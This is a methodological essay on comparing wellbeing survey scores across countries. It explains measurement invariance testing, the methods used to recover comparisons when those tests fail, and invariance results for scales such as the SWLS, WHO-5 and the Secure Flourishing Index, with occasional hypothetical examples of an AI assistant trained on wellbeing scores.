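Abdallah and Mahoney propose twelve elements of eudaimonia for official surveys, including a core set of four. They think even people who care only about happiness have reason to measure eudaimonia, because it tends to come earlier in the causal chain. Health officials track exercise for a similar reason, although they mainly want people to be healthy. Scoring the elements separately can also help show what kind of help to offer, since a group that lacks autonomy probably needs something different from a group that lacks purpose.

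In 2025, the OECD kept its question about whether people find what they do worthwhile as the only eudaimonic one in its core set. The OECD explains in an annex to its guidelines that worth, meaning and purpose appear in almost all the leading theories of eudaimonia, and that measures of them are statistically distinct from life satisfaction. People who find their lives worthwhile also tend to live longer and have better health. The OECD notes that changing the wording would have interrupted the records of the seven member countries that already ask the question regularly, including Mexico, South Korea and Norway.

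The boundary between the traditions is partly a matter of convention. In *Measuring affective components of subjective well-being*, a companion review for the OECD, Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues recommend measuring meaning as a feeling, alongside joy, pain and loneliness. Abdallah and Mahoney discuss hope as a possible part of eudaimonia, but the OECD grouped its new question about hope with life evaluation.

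It is also unclear where a list of such questions should stop. Oishi and Erin Westgate have argued that some people want a psychologically rich life more than a happy or meaningful one. They mean a life full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. Goodman and colleagues cite a review that found 196 facets of wellbeing in existing questionnaires, and calculate that researchers could make about 2.3 billion five-part models from them.

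AI developers have a strong practical reason to ask users about both satisfaction and worth. The question about worth takes a few seconds and could reveal the kind of loss the five users suffered. Averaging the two answers would hide that loss, because each user's average was the same before and after the year.

A second question, about meaning, also has to keep the same sense in translation. When European statistical offices asked about worthwhile activities in a 2013 survey, people in some languages thought the question was about their accomplishments, which can bring to mind money and careers, or about whether their actions were futile. An assistant rewarded for higher answers to a translation about accomplishments might steer Nadia to Dubai because money and career success would count as meaning.

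## How do researchers test whether a scale measures the same thing in two countries?

If people in one country give lower answers than people in another, they may be less satisfied, or the questions may work differently for them. Researchers can sometimes tell which by asking several questions about the same thing. Suppose people in Japan and Brazil gave similar answers to four of the five statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS), but people in Japan were much less likely to agree that they would change almost nothing about their lives. A difference in satisfaction should affect all five answers, so a difference in only one is probably due to something about that statement. Tests of measurement invariance apply the same reasoning statistically.

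### The factor model

The tests start from an equation for each person's answer to each item:

x = τ + λη + ε

For the SWLS statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the symbols mean the following:

- x is the person's answer, from 1 to 7.
- η (eta) is her satisfaction with life, the latent variable. It has no natural units, so researchers choose its zero point and its scale. Here, zero is the average satisfaction in one of the countries.
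- τ (tau) is the intercept, the answer to expect from someone whose η is zero.
- λ (lambda) is the loading, the amount by which the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit.
- ε (epsilon) is the error, which covers everything else that affects this answer.

If τ is 4 and λ is 0.8, a woman whose η is 1.5 should answer about 5.2. If she has just been thinking about a business that failed and answers 4, her ε is −1.2.

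Every item has its own intercept and loading, which may differ between countries. A scale is invariant if they are the same in both, so that equally satisfied people are expected to give the same answer wherever they live. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) explains that invariance makes scores comparable even when people in one country are more satisfied than people in the other.

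Errors average out over many people, so a country's average answer to an item is τ plus λ times the country's average η. A low average can therefore come from low satisfaction or a low intercept, and researchers can't tell which from one item's average.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance in stages, holding more of the model equal each time.

Configural invariance requires the same items to reflect the same latent variable in every country, but lets all the loadings and intercepts differ. The SWLS could fail here if its items formed one factor in one country and two in another. This is conceivable because two of the items concern the past more than the present: the one about having gotten the important things in life and the one about changing almost nothing. Researchers cannot compare countries' scores on the basis of configural invariance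 alone.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit difference in satisfaction changes the answer to a given question by the same amount in every country. Researchers can then compare how satisfaction relates to other variables. For example, they can test whether unemployment goes with a larger drop in satisfaction in Spain than in Chile.

Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which allows researchers to compare average levels of satisfaction.

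A fourth stage, strict invariance, also requires the errors to vary by the same amount in each country. Most researchers skip it because averages remain comparable without it when answers are continuous. But people answering surveys have to choose a whole number, and Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that comparing simple averages of such answers requires strict invariance. People near the top of a scale can err downwards but have little room to err upwards, so more error can lower their average. In the paper's simulations, ignoring unequal errors could lead researchers to find a difference that didn't exist nearly 20% of the time.

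### Two examples

Suppose researchers use three SWLS statements in countries A and B, where people are equally satisfied on average (η = 0). All the loadings are 1. In country A, all the intercepts are 5. In country B, people consider it boastful to talk about past success, so the two statements about the past have intercepts of 4.1, and the third has an intercept of 5.

| Statement | Average in A | Average in B |
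|---|---|---|
| "I am satisfied with my life" | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Average of the three | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Country B scores 0.6 lower because people there rate themselves more modestly, although they are no worse off. A government that directed help to the country with the lower score would be responding to this difference in how people answer rather than to greater need.

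Suppose the intercepts are equal but the loadings differ. All three loadings are 1 in country A, but in country B the two statements about the past have loadings of 0.5. An AI assistant raises everyone's satisfaction by 1.5 units. In country A, every answer rises by 1.5, and so does the average. In country B, one answer rises by 1.5 and the other two by 0.75, so the average rises by only 1. If a developer used the average as a training reward, the same benefit would produce a 50% larger reward in country A than in country B.

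The two problems affect different uses of a score. In the first example, the company could still compare improvements, but only if the intercepts stay fixed over time. Subtracting each person's earlier score from her later one then removes the difference in intercepts.

They may not. Leitgöb and colleagues describe research on "response shift", in which people change how they judge their lives between surveys. Someone who gets a raise beyond anything she ever expected to earn may revise her idea of what good pay is, which changes the intercept. She may also come to care less about pay than about time with her family, which changes a loading. If loadings stay the same, the change in a group's average answer to an item is:

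change in x = change in τ + λ × change in η

An assistant that discusses users' ambitions with them for a year could well shift their standards, which would change their scores even if their satisfaction stayed the same. Researchers can look for this by testing invariance between the first and second surveys, but the test detects a shift only if many people change their standards in the same direction.

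### Running the test

The standard method, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, fits the configural, metric and scalar models to the same data. The models are nested, meaning each is a more restricted version of the one before. Holding more numbers equal across countries can never bring a model closer to the data, so researchers look at how much worse the fit becomes. If equal loadings barely worsen it, they conclude that the loadings are close enough to equal, then test the intercepts the same way.

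A chi-square test can show whether the fit has worsened by more than chance would explain, but in large samples trivial differences are enough to fail a model. Researchers therefore rely more on two indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares a model with one in which the items are unrelated, with 1 the best score. The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, with 0 the best. By the usual rule, invariance holds if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, which applies this rule to a dental questionnaire, notes that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cut-offs.

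*Measurement Invariance of the Satisfaction with Life Scale Across 26 Countries* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies all the stages of testing to answers from 7,004 managers.

| Model | What it holds equal | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the latent variable | 0.964 | 0.141 |
| Metric | Also the loadings | 0.949 | 0.126 |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | 0.877 | 0.163 |

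Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI by 0.015, and also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.072. Jang and colleagues concluded that metric invariance held but scalar invariance did not.

The second conclusion is secure, because 0.072 is far beyond any cut-off researchers use. The first depends on the cut-off. A fall of 0.015 is too large under the usual rule, but Jang and colleagues allowed 0.02 at this stage, following simulations by Leslie Rutkowski and Dubravka Svetina. RMSEA is an even greater problem. By convention it should be below 0.05, which would have ruled out even the configural model. But RMSEA tends to rise with the number of groups, however well the model fits. Rutkowski and Svetina suggested a limit of 0.10 for ten or more groups, and Jang and colleagues extended it to 0.15 for their 26. The higher limit may be reasonable, but nobody had established a cut-off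 for so many countries.

Leitgöb and colleagues also point out that a scale can pass on an index for all the countries together and still fail for particular pairs of countries. Sterner (2025), in *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance*, lists cut-offs tailored to the data as a subject for future research.

### Recovering a comparison after a failed test

Full scalar invariance is rare in international surveys, so statisticians have developed ways to compare averages without it. Each method makes a weaker assumption than that all the intercepts are equal across countries.

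Partial invariance assumes that a few items, called anchors, work the same way everywhere. Researchers hold the anchors' intercepts and loadings equal and let those of the other items vary. The anchors then define a common scale, as *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) explains. A common rule is that two anchors are enough, although results from some simulations contradict it. Jang and colleagues kept the statements "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life" as anchors and let the intercepts of the other three items vary, which brought CFI back up to 0.939.

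With dozens of countries, choosing which items to free is slow and somewhat subjective, and sometimes the software cannot find a solution for the partial model. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reports this problem and instead uses alignment optimisation, which automates the choice. Alignment starts with the configural model, in which every country has its own intercepts and loadings. It then searches for the country averages and spreads of η that leave as few large differences in intercepts and loadings between countries as possible.

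Alignment works if most items function the same way in most countries. One rule of thumb is that fewer than a quarter of the intercepts and loadings should differ, though Leitgöb and colleagues report good results in some simulations where half did. They argue that the proportion matters less than whether the true pattern of differences is also the simplest one that fits the data. If a simpler pattern fits, alignment will produce that one instead.

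This can go wrong in the first example, where countries A and B are equally satisfied but two items have lower intercepts in country B. The same answers would result if people in country B were 0.9 units less satisfied and the remaining item had an intercept 0.9 higher there. Alignment would select this second explanation because it involves one unusual item rather than two. Partial invariance could lead to the same mistake, because the two biased items agree with each other and would pass as anchors. The adjusted comparison would then make country B look 0.9 units worse off than it is, a larger error than the 0.6 from the simple average.

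Alignment also has trouble when countries' averages really do differ, and researchers usually compare countries to study such differences. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) reports that in these cases alignment flagged differences in items where there were none. Alignment was also much worse at detecting unequal loadings than differences in the equivalent of intercepts.

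Approximate Bayesian invariance assumes that many items differ a little between countries and that the differences cancel out. Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a statement of what researchers consider likely beforehand. For example, researchers might expect that the difference between two countries' intercepts for an item is probably close to zero, with a variance of 0.01, so that about 95% of differences are smaller than 0.2. This suits a survey in which each translation is slightly off in its own way, but not one with a large difference that always points in one direction, such as country B's modesty. The model would tend to spread that difference over all three items and put country B about 0.6 behind, much as the simple average does, although researchers should be able to tell from the poor fit that something is wrong.

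Researchers also have to choose the variance. A larger variance lets the model fit better but means the countries share less of a common scale, and simulations have not settled which value to use. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that the choice can affect how countries rank even when the models seem to fit well.

Both alignment and the Bayesian method treat the majority as the norm, so if a scale works one way in 15 countries and another way in ten culturally related ones, the ten will tend to look like outliers. Newer methods sort countries into clusters within which a scale is invariant, but researchers can then compare countries only within a cluster. A company might, for example, be able to compare Egypt with Jordan but not with Japan.

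Moderated factor analysis lets intercepts and loadings depend on people's characteristics as well as their country. For example, the intercept for a person could be:

τ = τ₀ + τ₁ × age

Here τ₀ is the intercept at age zero, which isn't meaningful by itself, and τ₁ is the change in the intercept for each year of age. Older people may be more likely to say they have got the important things in life because they have had longer to get them. Jang and colleagues used a related method and found that countries' average ages explained part of the difference in that statement's intercept, but not the differences in the other two problem statements.

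This method suits cultures that don't follow national borders, because researchers can include characteristics like language, religion or migration. It assumes that researchers have measured the characteristics that matter and described their effects correctly, and that some items are unaffected by them. Sterner recommends drawing a causal diagram first, to show what might cause people to answer differently.

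### Single questions

None of these methods works as intended for a single question, such as the Cantril ladder or the life satisfaction question that the imaginary company asks. Researchers need several items to check whether one is out of line with the rest. A single question gives them only the average and spread of the answers in each country. Padgett (2026) explains in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* that they would need to work out at least four quantities from these two: the item's loading, the average and spread of the latent variable, and the spread of the errors.

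Padgett proposes a model that partly avoids this problem. It estimates where each country's answers lie on a common scale and how strongly the question separates happier from less happy people there. The model penalises differences between countries, so only those the data strongly support remain large. When Padgett applied it to a question about happiness, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey stood out from the average across a wide range of penalties.

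The model doesn't show why these countries stood out. Indonesians may be happier than other people, or they may tend to give higher answers, and Padgett says researchers can't tell which from one question. In India, the question seemed to separate happy from unhappy people less well, but Indians may instead vary more in how they answer. Padgett recommends the method only when no scale with several items is available. A developer could use it to choose which countries to look at more closely, but not to correct their scores.

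### Biases that affect every item

Using more items helps only if the bias differs between them. Suppose people in country B avoid high numbers and rate all three statements 0.9 points lower than equally satisfied people in country A. All three items then average 4.1, the same as if people in country B were 0.9 units less satisfied. The scalar model fits perfectly, and researchers wrongly conclude that country B is less satisfied.

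In the equation for averages, if every loading equals 1, lowering all the intercepts by 0.9 has the same effect as lowering average η by 0.9. If the loadings differ, a bias goes unnoticed when its size for each item is proportional to that item's loading. A proportional change in all the loadings also goes unnoticed. If people in country B used only the middle of the scale, so that all their loadings were half as large, the model would estimate equal loadings and less variation in satisfaction in country B.

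Adding more statements with the same answer scale would not solve this, since people would probably bring the same habit to each. Passing the scalar test therefore shows that the items give consistent estimates of the difference between two countries, but those estimates can all be wrong. Researchers also need other evidence about how people use the scale.

### Two people with the same score

Even perfect scalar invariance with no hidden bias does not make individuals' scores comparable. It ensures that two equally satisfied people have the same expected score, but a company deciding whom to help needs to know whether two people with the same score are equally satisfied. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) shows that scalar invariance does not guarantee that they are.

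Every score contains some error. A low score is more likely to come from someone who happened to answer low that day if most people in her country are very satisfied than if low satisfaction is common there. The best estimate of a person's satisfaction therefore lies between her own score and her country's average, and closer to the average when the scale is less reliable.

Sočan derives the expected difference in η between two people with the same total score:

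difference = κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)C

The first person belongs to a reference group whose average η is zero, and κ (kappa) is the average η in the second person's group. ω₁ and ω₂ (omega) are the scale's reliabilities in the two groups, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from η rather than error. C is the distance of the shared score from the reference group's average, in units of η. If the result is positive, the second person is probably better off than the first.

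Suppose two people, one from each group, get the same score on a scale with a reliability of 0.8 in both groups, and the second group's average is 0.5 standard deviations higher. Their expected true scores differ by 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.1 standard deviations, which Sočan would call negligible. If the reliability in the second group is only 0.7 and both people score two standard deviations below the first group's average, the difference grows to (0.5 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.1), or 0.35. With a perfectly reliable scale, there would be no difference.

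Sočan also reanalysed Slovenian adults' answers to a resilience questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. People with more education were more resilient on average, but the questionnaire was less reliable for them. Among people with the same score, the difference in resilience between the two education groups was negligible for most scores. It was notable only at scores of 12 or below, where people with more education were probably more resilient.

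The bias tends to be largest at extreme scores, and the company offers coaching to people with low scores. The company could correct for the bias by taking each country's average into account, but then two users who gave the same answers would get different offers because of where they live.

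## Do wellbeing scales pass these tests, and how much does failure matter?

Most wellbeing scales have roughly equal loadings in different countries, but their intercepts usually differ when researchers compare more than a few countries. Some methodologists think this rules out comparing countries' averages. Others think the tests are too strict or don't address what matters.

### Satisfaction with life

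Jang and colleagues let the intercepts vary for three SWLS statements, "The conditions of my life are excellent" and the two about the past. They then estimated that satisfaction among the managers in their sample was highest in Chile and lowest in Spain and Bulgaria.

*Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test, with 56,968 adults in 65 nations and 40 languages. People who answered in different languages in the same country counted as separate groups, for a total of 72. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI by 0.022, just over the study's limit of 0.020. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it by another 0.108, more than ten times the limit for that step. All five statements worked the same way in only seven of the 72 groups, including Lithuania, Serbia and English-speaking Canada.

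To compare averages anyway, Swami and colleagues removed Iraq, Nigeria and the Arabic speakers in the United Arab Emirates, and used the same two anchors as Jang's team. French-speaking Canadians, Israelis and Bosnians then had the highest satisfaction, and people in Taiwan, Japan and Ukraine the lowest. It is encouraging that two large studies settled on the same anchors, but both chose them because they varied least between countries, which does not prove that they are unbiased. The samples also differed in sex and age. All the Japanese participants were women, and their average age was 49, compared with 20 for the Indonesians.

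Scalar invariance held between men and women and across three age groups, but not between languages in any of the six countries where people answered in more than one. Canada, China and India came close. People may think of different things when they answer. Swami and colleagues cite interviews in which Germans explained life satisfaction in terms of basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese participants mentioned good living conditions such as a high income. In another study, elderly men in Britain associated life satisfaction with contentment, and elderly men in India associated it with closeness to their children.

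The results are worse for teenagers. Veljko Jovanović and colleagues tested the scale on 22,710 adolescents in 24 countries and regions. According to Swami and colleagues, the basic model fitted in only 19 of them, and only if it allowed answers to the two statements about the past to be related for reasons other than satisfaction. Partial scalar invariance held in nine. Teenagers have had little time to get "the important things" in life, so they may well read the statements about the past in different ways.

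### Parts of life and recent moods

The Personal Wellbeing Index measures how satisfied people are with eight parts of their lives, such as their health, safety, community and religion. *Measurement Invariance of Personal Well-being Index (PWI-8) across 26 Countries*, by Żemojtel-Piotrowska, Piotrowski and colleagues, tested the index on more than 5,500 university students. The researchers had to let six loadings vary to reach partial metric invariance, and 74 of the 208 intercepts to reach partial scalar invariance. The question about achievements worked differently mainly in Asian countries, and the one about community mainly in Latin American ones. In Poland and Brazil, the translations used one word for both "safety" and "security", so two questions that were meant to be separate overlapped.

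Żemojtel-Piotrowska and colleagues conclude that raw scores on this index aren't comparable across countries. But the adjusted averages correlated with the raw ones at 0.95, so letting 74 intercepts vary left the countries' broad order largely unchanged. A country in the middle of the list could still move several places.

The WHO-5 has produced both the best result and the worst. Caycho-Rodríguez, Vilca and colleagues (2023), in *Is the meaning of subjective well-being similar in Latin American countries?*, found strict invariance among 5,183 adults in 12 countries. The researchers recruited the participants online, and all of them answered in Spanish. Most had been to university, and 71% were women. The scale can evidently work the same way across countries, at least for people who have much in common.

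Philipp Sischka and colleagues found equal loadings but unequal intercepts in a study of adults in 35 European countries. In *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, Cosma, Költő and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 74,071 pupils aged 11 to 15 in 15 countries and regions. The scale failed even the configural test. Pupils' answers about feeling cheerful and feeling calm were more closely related than general wellbeing could explain, so Cosma and colleagues dropped the cheerfulness item and let the intercepts for feeling calm and feeling active vary.

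The shorter scale reached partial scalar invariance, but its anchors, the items assumed to work the same way in every country, were waking up rested and having an interesting daily life. A country where school starts early might look worse off than it is because its students wake up less rested. Dropping an item because it behaves differently makes a scale more consistent, but can also remove something people care about, such as cheerfulness, which is an obvious part of a good mood.

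The European Social Survey asked people in 2006 and 2012 how often in the past week they had felt happy, sad, lonely and so on. Sortheix and Weber (2023), in *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales*, kept three of its four pleasant items and five of its six unpleasant ones. They tested these items in up to 29 countries, and partial scalar invariance held across almost all of them and between the two years. They dropped the pleasant item about feeling calm and peaceful because it was also linked to unpleasant feelings. This is also a loss, because many people especially want to feel calm.

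### Flourishing

The Secure Flourishing Index measures VanderWeele's six domains with 12 questions. Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele (2019), in *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, found partial scalar invariance among about 8,900 people in five countries. The Americans scored lowest in every domain except happiness and finances. But they were customers of a financial institution and were 46 years old on average, while the participants in China, Cambodia, Mexico and Sri Lanka were younger clothing factory workers, so the differences may be due as much to age and occupation as to culture.

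*Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* uses a much larger sample of 124,993 people in 23 countries and territories. The six domains held up well, but every item worked differently in at least one country.

One difference per item is less serious than it sounds, because nearly 800 differences were possible. Each of the 12 items had a loading, an intercept and an error variance, and each of these could differ between a reference country and any of the 22 others. According to *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, most of the differences were in the error variances, which usually affect averages less than intercepts do.

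| Scale and study | People | Level reached | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWLS (Jang and colleagues) | 7,004 managers, 26 countries | Metric, then partial scalar | Intercepts of three of the five items |
| SWLS (Swami and colleagues) | 56,968 adults, 65 nations | Roughly metric, then partial scalar without three groups | All five items worked alike in only seven of 72 groups |
| SWLS (Jovanović and colleagues) | 22,710 adolescents, 24 countries and regions | Partial metric; partial scalar in nine | Basic model fitted in only 19 |
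| Personal Wellbeing Index (Żemojtel-Piotrowska and colleagues) | Over 5,500 students, 26 countries | Partial metric and partial scalar | Six loadings and 74 intercepts |
| WHO-5 (Caycho-Rodríguez and colleagues) | 5,183 adults, 12 Latin American countries | Strict | Nothing |
| WHO-5 (Sischka and colleagues) | Adults, 35 European countries | Metric | Intercepts |
| WHO-5 (Cosma and colleagues) | 74,071 adolescents, 15 countries and regions | None with five items; partial scalar with four | The cheerfulness item and two intercepts |
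| European Social Survey affect scales (Sortheix and Weber) | People aged 15 and over, up to 29 countries | Partial scalar in almost all countries | Two items dropped; some intercepts |
| Secure Flourishing Index (Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues) | About 8,900 adults, five countries | Partial scalar | Full scalar invariance |
| Secure Flourishing Index (*Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index*) | 124,993 adults, 23 countries and territories | Partial | Every item, in at least one country |

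Only one comparison passed every test, and it was among countries that share a language and much of their history. Elsewhere, loadings were usually similar enough to pass, sometimes after small changes, but intercepts were not. No single type of question explained all the failures. "Partial scalar invariance" can describe a scale with a few intercepts that differ between countries or one with only two usable anchors.

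### What the Global Flourishing Study can compare

The Secure Flourishing Index is the main composite score in the Global Flourishing Study. The study's first wave surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories on all six populated continents (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, *The Global Flourishing Study*, 2025). Each sample is approximately representative of the country's adults, and sample sizes range from 1,473 in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. The researchers plan to survey the same people every year for five years. Mainland China joined in the second wave, but no low-income country takes part.

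Indonesia had the highest average on the index (8.10 out of 10), followed by Israel (7.87) and the Philippines (7.71). Japan had the lowest (5.89), below Turkey (6.32) and the United Kingdom (6.79). VanderWeele and colleagues caution that people interpret the questions somewhat differently, and ask readers not to treat the averages as rankings.

Nine countries in the middle of the list, from Tanzania in ninth place to Germany in 17th, were within 0.18 points of each other. If Germans rated everything 0.2 points lower than equally flourishing people elsewhere, correcting for this would move Germany up to ninth. The ranking also depends on the choice of questions. Leaving out the two about money moves Brazil from 15th to ninth and Poland from fifth to eighth.

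The 2.2-point gap between Indonesia and Japan is harder to attribute to bias, which would have to lower Japanese answers by that much on average across 12 questions. VanderWeele and colleagues add that Japan also scores low on yes-or-no questions, so a preference for the middle of the scale can't be the only reason. But a modest person might also say no, and Egypt's averages on the satisfaction and ladder questions differed by even more than 2.2 points because of wording alone.

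Comparisons within countries are more reliable, because a bias that lowers everyone's answers in a country by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them. The study therefore analyses each country separately and then averages the results, which doesn't require the questions to work equally well everywhere. In every country, people who attended religious services at least weekly reported higher flourishing than people who never attended, and in nearly every country, employed people scored higher than unemployed people.

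The size of the differences is less certain. Employed Americans scored 1.50 points higher than unemployed Americans, but in Kenya the gap was only 0.09. Perhaps losing a job matters less where many people live by informal work. But Padgett's test for single questions suggests that many of the 11-point questions are worse at separating people with high and low wellbeing in India, Kenya and Tanzania. If so, the same loss of wellbeing would produce a smaller gap in Kenyan answers.

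Weak questions can shrink a difference, but they don't normally reverse it. In most countries, married people reported higher flourishing than single people, but in India and Tanzania single people scored higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. This finding is therefore more reliable than the Kenyan one, unless married and single Indians use the scale differently. It is only a correlation, though, and age may explain some of it, since single people are usually younger.

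Age is a more serious problem. Average flourishing rose from about 7.0 among people under 50 to 7.4 among those over 80, and VanderWeele and colleagues call the poor results for young people troubling. But age affected the intercepts of five of the 12 items, so some of the rise may come from how older people answer the questions.

Some of the difference may also come from how researchers reached respondents. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui found in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* that people answered the wellbeing questions very differently by telephone and online. Fifteen countries used both methods, and seven of the richest countries used only the web. Blanchflower and Bryson (2026) found in *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode* that wellbeing rose most clearly with age in online surveys, and that young people's higher rates of distress were much less apparent by telephone.

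In *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026) agree that the survey method probably affects the results, but they can't easily estimate by how much because the study didn't randomly assign people to a method. Gallup relied more on the telephone in poorer countries, so if people report higher wellbeing to an interviewer than on a web form, those countries will look better than they should. Part of a difference between Kenya and Sweden could then come from the survey method, and a researcher testing for invariance between countries could mistake it for a cultural difference.

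Repeated surveys avoid some of these problems because each person keeps answering by the same method, which lets researchers compare her answers over time. The main weakness is that many people drop out. Overall, 62% of first-wave participants answered again in the second wave, but only 23% did in Hong Kong.

### Whether invariance is necessary

In 2021, Christian Welzel, Ronald Inglehart and two colleagues argued that methodologists take failed tests too seriously. They think tests often fail for an arithmetic reason, because answer scales have a minimum and a maximum, whereas methodologists often conclude that people in different cultures understand the questions differently. Their research was about social and political values, but their argument applies to wellbeing too.

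Suppose everyone answers a question by adding 4 to their satisfaction, but the highest possible answer is 7. Five people in each of two countries answer as follows:

| | Satisfaction | Answers | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.0 |
| Country B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6.4 |

The line that best fits the answers has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 4 in country A, and a loading of 0.5 and an intercept of 4.9 in country B. If the scale also includes a statement so demanding that nobody reaches the top answer, its loading is the same in both countries. The scale then fails the test, although everyone understands both statements and answers them in the same way.

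Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that factor models designed for answers in ordered categories can allow for this. Cosma's team used such models, as did Sortheix and Weber, and both studies still found unequal intercepts. So the ends of the scale can't fully explain the unequal intercepts on wellbeing scales.

The problem isn't harmless just because its cause is arithmetical. People in country B are 3 units more satisfied than people in country A, but their average answer is only 2.4 points higher. If an assistant raised the satisfaction of someone in country B from 3 to 5, her answer would not change.

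Welzel and colleagues also question whether the items in an index need to reflect one underlying quantity. A consumer price index, for example, combines rent and bread because people pay for both, and nobody objects if the two prices move separately. Meuleman and colleagues reply that researchers who study values have not given enough reason to treat their scales this way, and that doing so makes the scales harder to check.

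The comparison with prices suits some wellbeing measures better than others. The five SWLS statements are meant to measure the same thing, so it is a bad sign if people's answers to them don't correlate. The Secure Flourishing Index combines health, money and character, which can reasonably vary independently. But even a wellbeing index whose questions don't need to correlate needs each question to be comparable across countries, just as a price index has to record the price of bread correctly in each country.

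Instead of testing for invariance, Welzel and colleagues suggest checking whether scores are linked to outside variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues object that this check is valid only if the scores are already comparable. Suppose people in richer countries learn to present their lives as successful and so give higher answers. Average reported satisfaction would then rise with national income even if people in rich and poor countries were equally satisfied. A researcher who expected money to make people happier would mistake the bias for evidence that they were right.

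Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke (2023) go further and argue that valid comparisons do not require full, partial or approximate invariance. They point out that partial invariance in effect removes different items for different countries, so countries are no longer compared on the same test. They prefer to keep all the items and treat the differences between them as a source of uncertainty.

In the earlier example of two equally satisfied countries, modesty about past success put country B 0.6 points behind. If researchers had drawn the three statements at random from all those they could have used, that gap would have a standard error of 0.3. Surveying more people would not reduce that error, but adding more statements would.

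This reflects uncertainty better than a ranking based on two anchors, but it assumes that the differences between items are random and tend to cancel out. If people in country B are modest about every kind of success, adding more statements about success will only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. They would have to decide whether modesty about success is part of satisfaction or a distortion of it, because this can't be determined statistically.

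Tenko Raykov replied to Robitzsch and Lüdtke that invariance is not sufficient either. Equal loadings and intercepts do not prove that the latent variable is the same in both groups. If Germans judged every SWLS statement by whether their basic needs were met and Chinese participants judged every one by their income, the loadings and intercepts could still match.

Christopher Bratt defends composite scores as descriptions. An average of 6.9 on a life satisfaction question correctly describes how people in a country answered, whether or not the scale passes any test. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the figures, and close to VanderWeele's preference for "ordered means" over rankings. It is a weaker defence of acting on them. A government that sends money to the country with the lower average assumes that people there are worse off, not only that they chose lower numbers.

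A scale can fail these tests and still be useful, or pass them without being valid. How much a failure matters depends on how large the bias is relative to the difference being measured. A bias of 0.3 points matters little when comparing Indonesia with Japan, but it makes a comparison of Sweden with Germany meaningless.

### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

Because the tests can't detect a bias that all the items share, researchers also check whether life evaluations vary with circumstances that should affect wellbeing. Unemployment and poor health go with lower life satisfaction in most countries, which is good evidence that the question measures something similar in different places. But this evidence doesn't show that country averages are comparable, since a bias shared by everyone in a country would leave these links unchanged.

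Immigrants offer a more direct test, since they bring their habits of answering but live under new conditions. The *World Happiness Report 2018* found that ranking countries by immigrants' answers to the Cantril ladder gave almost the same order as ranking them by the answers of people born there. If national differences came mainly from habits learned in childhood, immigrants from one country should answer much alike wherever they settle. The average in an immigrant's country of origin still had some influence, roughly 10% to 25%.

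This is strong evidence that living conditions affect ladder scores, but weaker evidence that the ladder has no cultural bias, because immigrants can also change how they answer. They often answer in a new language and may start comparing themselves with new neighbours. People also choose where to move, so those who settle in Denmark may differ from those who settle elsewhere.

Researchers can also check wellbeing scores against objective conditions. *The Global Flourishing Study national report card* compares the 12-question index with a seven-indicator index of objective flourishing. The correlation was 0.32 using data on individuals but only 0.15 using country averages, which could easily be due to chance with 22 countries. The result therefore gives no reason to trust the index's ranking of countries. A perfect match would be strange, though, because objective indicators leave out much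 of what the questions cover, such as purpose and contentment with friends.

Different outside standards can also favour different measures. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, ranks Indonesia tenth for flourishing and 89th on the ladder, and Uzbekistan fifth for flourishing and 59th on the ladder. A researcher who expected wellbeing to follow wealth would prefer the ladder, but someone who thought health and friendship mattered more might prefer the flourishing score.

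Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Most sites had estimated cash incomes of less than $1,000 per person a year. Life satisfaction still averaged 6.8 out of 10 overall, and at several sites it was above 8, about as high as in Scandinavia.

One interpretation is that people can live very satisfying lives without much money if they have close communities and access to nature. Another is that an 8 means something different in a small village than in Stockholm. Either would explain the high answers, so the survey can't distinguish between them. It does show that people with low incomes can report high satisfaction, so an aid programme that used the question to find people in need might miss some very poor communities.

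### Which comparisons the evidence supports

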